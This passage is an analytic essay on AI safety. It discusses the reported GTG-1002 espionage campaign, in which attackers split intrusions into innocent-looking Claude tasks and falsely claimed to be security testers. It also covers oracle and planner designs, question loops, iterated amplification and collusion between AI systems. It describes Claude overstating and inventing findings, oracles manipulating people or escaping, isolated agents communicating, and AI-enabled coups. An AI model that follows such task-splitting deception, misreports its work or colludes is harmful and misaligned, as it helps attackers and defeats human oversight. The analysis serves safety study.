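Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes it is sponsored by the Chinese state. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

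The group had built software that used Claude to divide each attack into separate technical tasks and assign them to other copies of Claude. Anthropic says each task looked legitimate in isolation. The software tracked the whole attack and collected the results, so the other copies could do the work without being told its purpose.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. The people picked the targets and made a few important decisions, such as whether to go from studying a network to breaking into it and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the next stage.

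This is very close to the routine that the bounded-task proposal recommends. The attackers' reviews took minutes, whereas the national programme allowed a day for each task. The attackers could presumably be quick because they only had to check whether a result was useful to them, and didn't mind what else it might damage.

Even so, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The group therefore had to verify every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

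The GTG-1002 campaign differs from the experiment by Jones and colleagues in two ways. First, Claude carried out the harmful steps itself, so the group didn't need a weak, willing model for them. Second, many of the tasks were harmless only if the network's owner had agreed to them. Breaking into a network is a normal job for a security company with the owner's permission, and a crime without it. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. The campaign therefore depended on a lie as well as on the division into small tasks, and we can't tell from Anthropic's account how far the division would have got them without the lie.

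Others doubted the account itself. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff", according to an article on Digitpatrox. The article also notes that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. Experts cited in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought the company had exaggerated the AI's independence and played down the human role.

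The 80% to 90% figure deserves some suspicion. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, so its records omit any work the group did by other means. The company also sells AI for defending against attacks like this one. But the critics mostly dispute how much the people contributed, and few of their objections cast doubt on whether a series of ordinary-looking jobs ended in real break-ins. If the people did contribute more than Anthropic thinks, more of the danger lay in the planning.

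### The cases of 2026

Anthropic later compared GTG-1002 with other attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's behaviour to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100 but had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones.

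Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because of how it connected the techniques. If they are right, a reviewer with only a list of the techniques would have had little reason to worry more about this group than the others. But the comparison is slightly circular because the risk score partly measures how much the AI contributed, so a campaign run largely by AI was likely to score highly.

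Campaigns like this were still uncommon in Guru and colleagues' data. Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, for instance by writing malicious software, and only 54 of the 832 used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the increase.

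By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, worked in roughly the way GTG-1002 did. The report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which the company links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI ran much of the operation, and people stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows. In another case, criminals broke into a software company and then took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

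Across these operations, people still set the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, which are not typical of misuse. Press reports such as CyberScoop's describe the same document, so they don't confirm it independently. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of one of the Russian group's methods, which provides modest outside support.

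### The distance to a decisive outcome

These cases are all small compared with a decisive outcome. Jones and colleagues asked for single programs, pictures and tweets. The espionage campaigns were much larger, but they required no new way to cause harm. Human hackers had broken into networks in the same broad stages for decades before AI could help them. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available security tools and put its own effort into connecting them.

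The campaigns resemble the rewriting of Bun more than the failed research papers, because most of the plan existed before the AI started. They are good evidence that individually permitted tasks can add up to a harm people already know how to cause, but weak evidence about harms nobody yet knows how to cause, because an attacker has no known way to divide that work.

The attackers also needed a model that would carry out the harmful step. In the experiments, the weak model could do this because the step was easy. In the espionage cases, people approved the harmful steps, and an AI they had deceived carried them out. Most attackers of this kind should fail if the harmful step is very difficult and its purpose is hard to disguise, as may well be true of the last step towards a decisive outcome. For example, releasing machines to melt every GPU on Earth would be far beyond any weak model, and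 a strong model would be unlikely to mistake it for a harmless task.

This is reassuring about outsiders, but less so about the people who run the national programme. They wouldn't need a weak and willing model, because they could take the last step themselves. If they decided to use their finished defence to threaten a neighbouring country, the AI's refusal to help would stop them only if they still needed its abilities.

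## Whether the planner becomes the dangerous part

Bounding the AI's tasks does nothing to bound the decisions of the officials who plan the national programme. A sceptic can therefore object that the proposal only moves the danger of one large task from the AI to the planner. This relocation argument has four premises:

1. Very few of the possible courses of action lead to a decisive outcome, so reaching one means finding a rare path among many.
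2. Somebody or something has to search for that path.
3. If each task is too small to contain the search, the planner does it.
4. The danger lies in the search, whoever or whatever does it.

If all four are true, the programme could make every task perfectly safe and still face the danger it started with.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post that paraphrases a conversation with Wentworth, explains why so much might depend on the search for plans. It considers a list of every possible plan for curing cancer. Most of the plans don't work, and most of those that might work involve gathering resources and power, because these help with almost any difficult goal. Most ways of gathering power harm people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident. Wentworth concludes that "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans",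 even for an oracle that only lists them. There are so many possible plans that a careful reader might have to go through a huge number to find one that works and does no harm. He suspects that many people instead imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

### Sharing out the search

The planner may not have to do the searching when the tasks are small. Suppose a lock has ten dials with ten digits each, which makes ten billion combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, ten people can take one dial each and find its digit in at most ten tries. Together they find the right combination, although none of them did a large search and the planner only handed out the dials.

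If the lock gives no feedback until all ten digits are right, the same ten people can still divide up the combinations, but each now has a billion to try. A search can be split into small tasks only if people can recognise partial progress.

A test can show whether each repair to a software flaw worked. The overall strategy against a hostile AI is harder to check this way, because people may not learn that an essential piece was missing until the attack comes.

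The planner may also have little searching to do because somebody has already thought of the plan. One sentence is enough to describe running fifty researchers as fast software, but the engineering is far beyond us. Yudkowsky's point that people can't perform a pivotal act without AGI shows, at most, that some part of the work is beyond them, not that choosing the tasks is.

### Passing a plan through human hands

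The most disputed premise is that the danger lies in the search, and Yudkowsky and Ngo spent much of their 2021 debate on it. Ngo asked about a system that can make much better plans than any person but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked why passing the output through people would make it safer. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a superintelligence sending the DNA sequence for a nanomachine it designed straight to a laboratory and a person reading the sequence and retyping it into an email. The person makes this safer only if they understand the sequence well enough to notice that something is wrong.

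According to Yudkowsky, what matters is "the work you're trying to do", regardless of how the system does it. He had tried to explain this before with an imaginary time machine that has no mind and produces whichever outputs will actually lead to more paperclips. Its outputs would be dangerous even though it wants nothing, because it selects them only by how many paperclips follow.

Ngo then contrasted a planner that solves problems about hypothetical situations with an agent that pursues goals in its real situation. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner might be somewhat safer if anyone could build one, but said its users could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical situation, which would give them the dangerous system without changing anything inside it. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and the moderator, said some listeners would still object that the planner only describes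 plans that would work, while the agent carries them out. Yudkowsky accepted that this is a real difference, but said a single extra command would turn the planner into the agent.

In his best reply, Ngo distinguished between a planning system's effort to solve the problem and its effort to manipulate the people who will carry out the plan. He asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulation. Yudkowsky answered that a system able to design nanomachines is lethal if it spends even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never completes the thought. He also doubted that the system would keep the two activities separate internally. By analogy, he said somebody could in principle build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, but the first AI trained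 to drive red cars will probably be able to drive blue ones too.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement about narrow engineering systems. Ngo suggested comparing how much a system gains in training from learning to model people with how much it gains from becoming a better engineer. If modelling people helps very little, the system may never learn to do it. Yudkowsky replied that humans never gained any evolutionary advantage from nuclear power plants. Evolution selected for chipping flint axes and outwitting rivals, and the same genes also gave humans the ability to build reactors. He did count a narrow nanotechnology designer that never grasps the bigger picture among the more plausible "miracles" that could save us.

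Ngo also proposed having the system output only short, high-level plans, which would leave less room for hidden manipulation. Yudkowsky pointed out that he could write a perfectly safe program of this kind in one line, by having it print an order telling Ngo to save the world. A plan is useful only if it contains something people couldn't easily have worked out themselves, and he thinks the danger depends on how hard the AI had to work to find it.

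This argument is strong against letting an AI find the whole plan, but much weaker when people find it. Yudkowsky worries about a powerful search that ignores what people value. An official who wants to protect the grid wouldn't seriously consider poisoning every foreign engineer. Any planner who succeeds will have a powerful result, but one who cares about people is much less likely to kill them as a side effect.

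### Where the danger begins

Ngo raised another objection in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. He replaced "cure cancer" with a series of other goals: beating a grandmaster at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time. Chess programs also search for moves by their consequences, yet they are harmless, so we can't tell from the argument alone which goals are dangerous to search for.

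One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy the goal is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be very hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably do it. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty instead of at half or ten times that. Another commenter considered a company that must sell a real product against established competitors. He argued that an AI that can outwit competitors is not far from realising that it could outwit people in general.

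Nobody in the discussion could say exactly where the line is. But these answers give some support to the idea of bounded tasks, because designing one sensor is easier and more isolated than planning a national defence. Planning the defence means predicting what enemies, allies and voters will do, so an AI that does it is much more likely to be over the line than one that designs the sensor.

### Counting choices in bits

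An official may sign every order without having done much of the planning. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post from 2008, offers a way to put a number on this. List every possible outcome and rank them by preference. Then count how many are at least as good as the one you achieved:

bits of optimization = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), achieving the second best of eight outcomes counts as log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimisation, because two of the eight are at least that good. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

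Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible plans for the defence, or about a million. The AI narrows them to the best eight, and an official picks the best of those:

AI: log₂(2²⁰ / 8) = 17 bits

Official: log₂(8 / 1) = 3 bits

The official has the legal authority, but the AI did 17 of the 20 halvings, so the official is close to being a planner in name only. Even a random pick from the eight would score about 1.1 bits on average, because it would usually beat some of the others.

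Now suppose the officials first rule out every plan that needs secret facilities or control over another country, which leaves 4,096. The AI narrows these to eight, and the officials choose the best. The officials have supplied 8 bits at the start and 3 at the end, while the AI has supplied 9. The final choice looks the same as before, but people did more than half of the narrowing. If the programme wants people to do the planning, their initial limits may matter more than their final choice.

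Counting every human decision can also overstate how much control people have, because only choices that affect where the programme ends up matter. An official who chooses from eight options at each of 3,000 steps supplies up to 9,000 bits in total. But if the options at a step are eight sensor designs that would serve the same strategy equally well, choosing among them doesn't change the programme's outcome.

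One warning sign would be that the AI's recommendation almost always predicts the official's decision. This might happen because the official has grown tired after hundreds of reviews, or because the AI is very good at working out what the official wants. The record of decisions would look much the same in both cases.

The measure also depends on how people count the plans. If somebody adds a million plans that any clerk would dismiss, the AI's score rises by almost one bit, though the AI has done no extra work. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces simple counting with the probability of doing as well by default, if nobody acted. Someone must still find the right default, which one commenter considers basically the whole problem. Yudkowsky himself says that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems.

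The score also depends only on an outcome's rank, so the second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The 2023 review includes formulas meant to correct this by taking into account how good each outcome is. With one of them, adding a terrible outcome that never happens can make the score as low as you like. The review ends without a satisfactory measure.

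The score doesn't measure effort either, as commenters on both posts complained. One of them imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press, one producing the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing the first gets a vastly higher score.

The most important limit of this argument is that a few bits can decide the most important outcome. Yudkowsky's own post includes a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it takes one bit. If four of the eight plans would let the officials dominate neighbouring countries and four wouldn't, one bit of human choice settles the question those countries care about most. The people behind GTG-1002 made only a few of the decisions in their campaign, but they chose whom to attack. A low human score is a good reason to ask who is really planning, but it doesn't prove that the human choices were unimportant.

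### A person as planner

Making a person the planner has obvious advantages. Most people want other people to survive. A person searches slowly and will never consider most of the extreme plans a superintelligence might find. Courts can punish a person, colleagues can overrule them, and most officials expect to leave office eventually.

Some of these advantages are also weaknesses. A planner too limited to find a dangerous plan may also be too limited to find one that works. Christiano's point that genies can help people plan applies to people with bad intentions too. An official with thousands of finished AI results is far more capable than one without them.

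Arbital's page on task-based AGI calls the operators' temptation a moral hazard. People are tempted by a sovereign mainly while they are building it, because they can still decide what it will pursue, but users of a task-based AGI are tempted for as long as they use it. In the national programme, each of the 3,000 tasks is another opportunity to order something for private or party advantage.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, compared several ways AI safety work might succeed, including by their "reliance on human safety", roughly how much they depend on people having sound values and judgment. He rated this reliance low for a sovereign AI that takes over the world and pursues human values, and high for a limited AI that people use for one pivotal act. Besides the risk of greedy or cruel operators, he has warned that AI systems could give people so much power so quickly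 that their moral development can't keep up. An AI that is sincerely trying to help could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

A commenter disputed the high rating for the limited AI. He imagined highly competent, careful people using it to stop unsafe AI projects, preventing the problems that Dai describes. Another commenter replied that this makes failure less likely but leaves the plan just as reliant on people. Both points seem right. A careful team offers protection, but if that team goes wrong, the AI's own values do nothing to correct it.

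Until now, a leader who wanted to abuse great power has needed other people's help. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a government can't antagonize its police, soldiers and intelligence officers too much, because they could overthrow it or let others do so. Automation weakens this check. It may also help a government predict protests and shut them down before they exert much pressure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about dictators, who would no longer need other people if AI systems that obey them could perform the key functions of the state.

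Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), who study AI-enabled coups, also worry about losing the check that comes from needing many people to cooperate. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how such a coup might begin. The head of an AI company and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to its next system. With no effective oversight, some of them gradually start using it to consolidate their own power. This coup might need only a few conspirators, whereas traditional coups required many.

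Suppose a leader needs help from 300 people to abuse the finished defence, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing or raising the alarm. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If AI does the work of all but five of them, the chance falls to about 5%.

This overstates the protection that people used to provide, because workers can refuse only if they know what they are part of. Most people on the atomic bomb project that Leslie Groves and Robert Oppenheimer directed knew little beyond their own jobs. The same is true of AIs given bounded tasks. An AI that designs one sensor without knowing its purpose can't plot against the country, but it also can't object when the officials plan to misuse the sensor, which makes the planner less accountable.

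Misuse of power could also lead back to the original danger of AI takeover. In a discussion of AI-enabled coups, one commenter argued that anyone attempting a coup would have to trust the AI to carry it out, and couldn't easily use people to control the AI at the same time. A misaligned AI might then easily take power for itself.

### Dividing the authority

The programme could instead divide the planner's job. For example, one ministry might propose the tasks, a legislative committee might approve each use of the results, and the armed forces might hold the equipment but be unable to switch it on alone. If each had an independent 5% chance of going along with an abuse, all three would do so in about one case in 8,000.

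The offices may not be independent, though. If the same AI briefs all three, it can mislead them in the same way. Suppose it gives each office a shortlist of eight options that fit one overall strategy. The three institutions would formally make the decisions, but the AI would have done most of the planning. The offices would be much more independent if each used a different adviser and the legislature could write its own list of forbidden plans before seeing any proposals.

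Dividing the job also makes it harder to do well. The weekly burst of network traffic and the voltage dip suggested an attack only to someone who knew about both, and separate offices may never compare them. An institution is harder to abuse when nobody in it sees the whole plan, but then its staff may also not notice that the plan won't work.

Internal checks also do not protect people outside the institution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that leading countries or companies could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in their own favour. A ministry, a legislature and an army might all sincerely believe this is in the national interest. A foreign government with a veto would protect against this better than a fourth domestic office, though it would probably slow the programme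 further.

### An AI that advises

Drexler expects people to use advanced AI for strategy and argues that they can do so safely. He starts with the fear that an adviser will manipulate whoever receives the advice. If developers optimize advice for its results, they are in effect maximizing

P(people accept the advice) × value if they follow it

Suppose an adviser scores each plan by multiplying its value if the officials follow it by its chance of winning their approval. Plan A is worth 100 but has only a 40% chance of approval if the adviser describes it honestly, so it scores 40. Plan B is worth 50 and has a 90% chance, so it scores 45. An honest adviser recommends plan B. A dishonest adviser can do better by hiding plan A's drawbacks. If this raises the chance of approval to 95%, plan A scores 95.

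Drexler proposes that developers remove the first factor and optimize advice only for its value if people accept it. Plan A then scores 100 however the adviser describes it, so hiding its drawbacks doesn't raise its score. The adviser can also offer a set of options with different costs, benefits and risks, leaving out only those that another option beats on every count. People can then choose the trade-off they prefer.

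This would remove an incentive to manipulate people, provided developers can train an AI this way. That may be difficult because they often can't observe how well a plan would have worked if people had followed it, though they can usually observe what reviewers thought of it. Ngo raised this difficulty himself when he tried to predict Yudkowsky's reply during their debate. A system trained on reviewers' feedback may learn to produce plans that they rate highly.

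An honestly described plan can still be dangerous. Drexler notes that removing the incentive to manipulate doesn't by itself prevent options that meet a request perversely. To avoid those, people must rely on the quality of the options and how well they are assessed. He also expects competition to work against honest advice. If companies succeed by attracting demand for their systems' output, the most popular advisers may be the most seductive, just as the news stories that get the most attention are often false.

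He is more confident that people will keep strategic decisions for themselves. He accepts that speed favours AI control in missile guidance and financial trading, but argues that quality matters more than speed in strategy. The United States, for example, has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though it allows for an almost immediate counterstrike. People can likewise choose a strategy slowly and approve fast responses in advance. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody more powerful removes them.

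Officials will probably keep the final decision, but they could still give up most of the planning. Drexler suggests that under time pressure, a decision maker could scan a menu of excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice". If it takes 20 bits to specify a plan, an official who picks from eight options supplies only 3 of them. The result may be excellent if the AI prepared the menu well and in good faith, but an official making a gut choice would have very little chance of noticing if it didn't.

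Soares doubts that people could check such options properly even with more time. He argues that a real plan is more like a tree than a story. An AI might propose to run some experiments, study the results and then decide how to build a machine. Anyone who approves this is also trusting the AI with choices it hasn't made yet. A sequence of bounded tasks answers part of this objection, because the officials can approve the experiments now and decide about the machine later. It answers much less if the AI also writes the next menu of options. In Christiano's variant, the system mostly predicts what instruction a person would have given, so it would choose nearly every branch.

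### How much of the danger moves

One of the two dangers the programme would face is that a powerful search finds a plan that works but harms people, because nobody directed the search towards what those people value. This danger shrinks if people do most of the searching, but nearly all of it moves to the AI planner if an AI plans the whole sequence. Having a person approve each task then helps only to the extent that the person understands the strategy.

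The other danger is that people deliberately misuse what they have built. Dividing the work doesn't create this danger, since someone could also misuse an obedient AGI by giving it a single open-ended order. But a sequence keeps the same people in charge for years while their power grows, and the AI systems they use may be unable to detect what their tasks contribute to. A long sequence also gives colleagues, courts and partner governments many more chances to intervene than a single order would. Whether dividing the work increases or reduces the danger depends mainly on whether any of them can actually stop the next task.

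The relocation argument is therefore only partly right. The total danger could fall a lot if the tasks show partial progress, as the clicking dials do, and the remaining strategy is simple enough for several independent groups of people to work out. It falls much less if the strategy is too hard for them, as it may well be when the enemy is a hostile AI. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did the engineering well but chose their research directions badly, so for now a programme would have a practical reason to leave the planning to people. That reason will weaken as AI planners improve, and a programme falling behind a rival would find it hard to refuse an AI planner that was better than its people.

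## What chaining and repeated questioning add and remove

Officials can hand the planning to an AI without deciding to, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and following its advice, even while they order only one bounded task at a time.

Suppose the grid's control software crashes about once a week and nobody knows why. The programme could give one AI system a month to find the fault, or it could order thirty one-day jobs, each from a fresh copy of the system that sees the software and a page of notes. A system that works for a month builds up an understanding of the fault, but it also has time to form a scheme of its own and work towards it. Splitting the work into one-day jobs interrupts both processes. But the jobs will succeed only if something carries the findings from one day to the next, and whatever does that could also carry a scheme.

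### The question loop

An oracle only answers questions, so it can't repair the software itself. But a short program can put a loop around it:

1. Send the oracle the goal, a record of everything tried so far, and the question "What is the next step?"
2. Carry out the step it suggests.
3. Add the result to the record.
4. If the software still crashes, start again.

The oracle, the record and the program together behave like something that pursues a goal, even though the oracle hasn't changed and no single answer contains the whole job. For example, if a step fails because a file is locked, the next answer will probably be a way to unlock it.

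The record carries information from one round to the next, even if the oracle remembers nothing between calls. The program can use the results to correct a plan that was wrong at the start. A failure uses up only one round, so if each suggestion independently has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works in ten rounds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The program can also request several suggestions each round, test them and keep the best.

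Repetition also gives harmful answers more chances to get through. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous suggestions, and the program repeats the question whenever the filter blocks one. After 100 dangerous suggestions, there is about a 63% chance that at least one has got through. If people keep whichever suggestion reads best, they also select for persuasive writing.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay by Gwern Branwen, quotes Holden Karnofsky's argument for building AI as a tool. He says a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score best. The tool then displays that action, while the agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, shows a driver the best route and has no reason to trick anyone into taking it. In the question loop, step 2 turns the display into an action. Karnofsky's distinction still holds if a person seriously considers each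 suggestion, but not if a person or program always follows it.

The essay also summarises Bostrom's worries about oracles, including that an oracle could make its job easier by making the world more predictable. If the programme scores an oracle on its forecasts of electricity demand, the oracle does better when demand is steady, so it might recommend rationing whenever somebody asks how to prevent blackouts. A single answer gives it little influence over demand, but in a daily loop it has hundreds of chances a year to push demand in the direction it prefers.

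Gwern expects people to remove the pause between display and action, partly because having a person in the loop limits how fast the loop can run. If human review takes half of each cycle, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. In the national programme, the AI might finish a task in one hour and then wait eight working hours for a review. Removing the reviewer would make the loop nine times as fast.

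The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think should learn more from the same effort. Since an agent can restrict itself to answering questions, the best agent should also be at least as good as the best tool. The size of the difference is unclear, and it could be modest, because language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything. The argument about speed doesn't depend on this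 difference.

The AI might even recommend the change itself, as *Tools want to become agents* points out. Suppose officials ask for the best plan that fits their money, energy and political influence. The AI is one of their most powerful resources, so the best plan may well be to let it run things.

By 2026, question loops were an everyday way to write software. In Claude Code, the model proposes a command, the tool runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes another. By default, the tool used to ask the user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August, an automatic classifier would make most of these decisions in new sessions on several of its paid plans. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission requests. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*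 usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but he reviews each step when the work affects other teams. Because Anthropic is describing its own satisfied customers, this is better evidence that loops are common than that they work well.

### Removing the context and the stake

A language model's context is the text it has in view when it answers. If each of the thirty jobs starts with an empty context, the copy doing the twelfth can't remember what the eleventh was trying to achieve. The copies could then coordinate a ten-step scheme only through the notes, unless they all arrived at it independently. This is an advantage because people can read a page of notes far more easily than they can work out what a system has been planning for a month. They can also limit what the notes contain, but later copies will know less about the fault.

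Developers can try to remove the AI's stake in later steps too. For example, Bostrom describes an oracle that aims to answer only one question, so it gains nothing by making later questions easier.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which an oracle of unlimited intelligence earns the highest possible reward by escaping. In one of their designs, the oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe, and it receives a separate reward for each question. They warn that if the rewards were not separate, the oracle might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release.

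Separate rewards work only if people can settle one answer before asking for the next. Suppose reviewers are confident that all 32 possible 5-bit messages are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, but they would have approved only the separate halves, not any of the 1,024 combinations. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, the two oracles could each supply part of a message that persuades people to release them both. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can break into pieces and verify one piece at a time.

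The other design, the counterfactual oracle, addresses the problem that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose officials ask how many substations will fail next winter. An honest forecast of 40 would lead to repairs, after which perhaps only 5 would fail. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore lose points for a useful warning, and would score better with a forecast that comes true because people believe it.

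A counterfactual oracle instead forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the machine hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. The rest of the time, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the true outcome, and S is a score that is highest on average for an honest estimate. I is 1 if the machine hid the answer and 0 if it didn't. The oracle can't profit from influencing its readers, because it earns nothing whenever it has any. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses this in a diagram where the state of the actual world has no effect on the reward.

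Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the published forecast is 6, the company earns 7.8. For the published forecast to be correct, it would have to be 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle, which is designed to predict the profit if nobody sees the forecast, learned to answer 6. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast, but not when people did.

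This method works only if the automatic system can measure the outcome and the oracle can't manipulate it. It suits forecasts much better than designs, since people can't test a sensor without seeing its design. After hiding an answer, officials also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle's forecast might account for them reading the second one's answer, and would then no longer describe a world in which they read none. If the machine hides 1% of answers, the oracle can learn from only about 30 of every 3,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides answers only in the model of the world the system uses for planning, so people could still read them.

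Both designs also assume that the oracle pursues exactly the reward its makers specify. If training has given it some other goal, ending the reward after each question won't stop it from pursuing that goal across questions.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's training method, iterated amplification, uses repeated questioning to build more capable AI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a cycle. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI model and combines the replies. The developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, so the person has better assistants in the next cycle.

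At first the model can't answer any questions, so it can only learn to copy what the person can answer alone. If the person always asks five smaller questions, the second cycle combines the person's own work with five imitations of it, which makes 6 pieces of work. The third combines 31, the fourth 156 and the fifth 781. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating the work of a very large team, without anyone having to assemble one.

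Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small mathematical tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A fixed program took the person's place. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computing per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers say these results don't show whether people can divide interesting real problems, which Ought studied more directly in its experiments on factored cognition.

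The trained model answers in one go, perhaps with shortcuts that nobody demonstrated, instead of working through the small questions. Reviewers therefore lose the steps they could have checked. One later version, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), has the person and the AI assistants inspect the new model together at intervals during training.

Yudkowsky doubts that such a team would stay harmless as it became more capable. He imagines workers who start with only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop work for good that evening. He asks how a long relay of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they did, none of them would understand it, so none could tell whether the team as a whole was using it for good or evil. He also suggests that the relay might try many variations, keep whichever its workers approved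 of most, and so end up manipulating them.

Christiano thinks AI systems go wrong because of particular kinds of optimization. He plans to start with weak systems that don't do these kinds of optimization, combine them in ways that don't introduce any, and repeat. He doesn't claim that well-meaning parts always make a well-meaning whole, and he accepts that he is "back to square one" if the workers carry out a dangerous search without realising it. He sees this as a disagreement about how far people can break up intellectual work, and would like to settle it by experiment.

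Small errors in imitating people could add up too. In an exchange about the variant in which an AI predicts people's orders, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines something important that a person would say in at least one round out of 100. "Stop, this has gone too far" might be an example. A system that always predicts the most likely response will predict that the person doesn't say it. If the person says it in one round out of 100, the system will be right 99% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, a real person would almost certainly say it at least once, but the simulated person never would. Choosing responses at random with the right probabilities would fix this simple case. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would notice that the person had gone too long without saying it, but still worried about a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds.

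### Whether separate systems would collude

The two colluding oracles had a shared interest in escaping. Drexler argues in chapter 20 of his report that developers can easily prevent this kind of cooperation. Collusion is harder when there are many systems with different training and objectives, and when a single defector can spoil it. It is also harder when each system knows little about the wider situation and makes one decision that the others mostly can't observe.

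He thinks developers would create these conditions anyway, because they produce better answers. For the sensor, several different systems could propose designs, and others could look for faults. Each would start with no memory of earlier problems and receive only the information relevant to its job. A hidden flaw would have to get past every critic.

Drexler also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and coordinate with them despite being almost completely isolated. He replies that such systems would also infer that critics unlike them exist and conclude that deception was risky or impossible.

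The argument works only if developers can control what each system knows. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated. Developers also often prefer arrangements that Drexler would expect to favour collusion. In Sumner's rewrite of Bun, for instance, the workers were copies of one model and could see one another's work.

Even without collusion, an order can gain authority as one system passes it to another. When a copy of Claude delegates a job, the second copy receives the order where a user's instructions normally appear, so every order looks authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks both ends of the handover. It can block a job that the user didn't ask for, and after the second copy finishes, it reviews everything that copy did. The classifier doesn't read the model's own explanations,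 so they can't sway its decision. But if the final review finds a problem, the classifier only attaches a warning to the results.

### Innocent steps of thought

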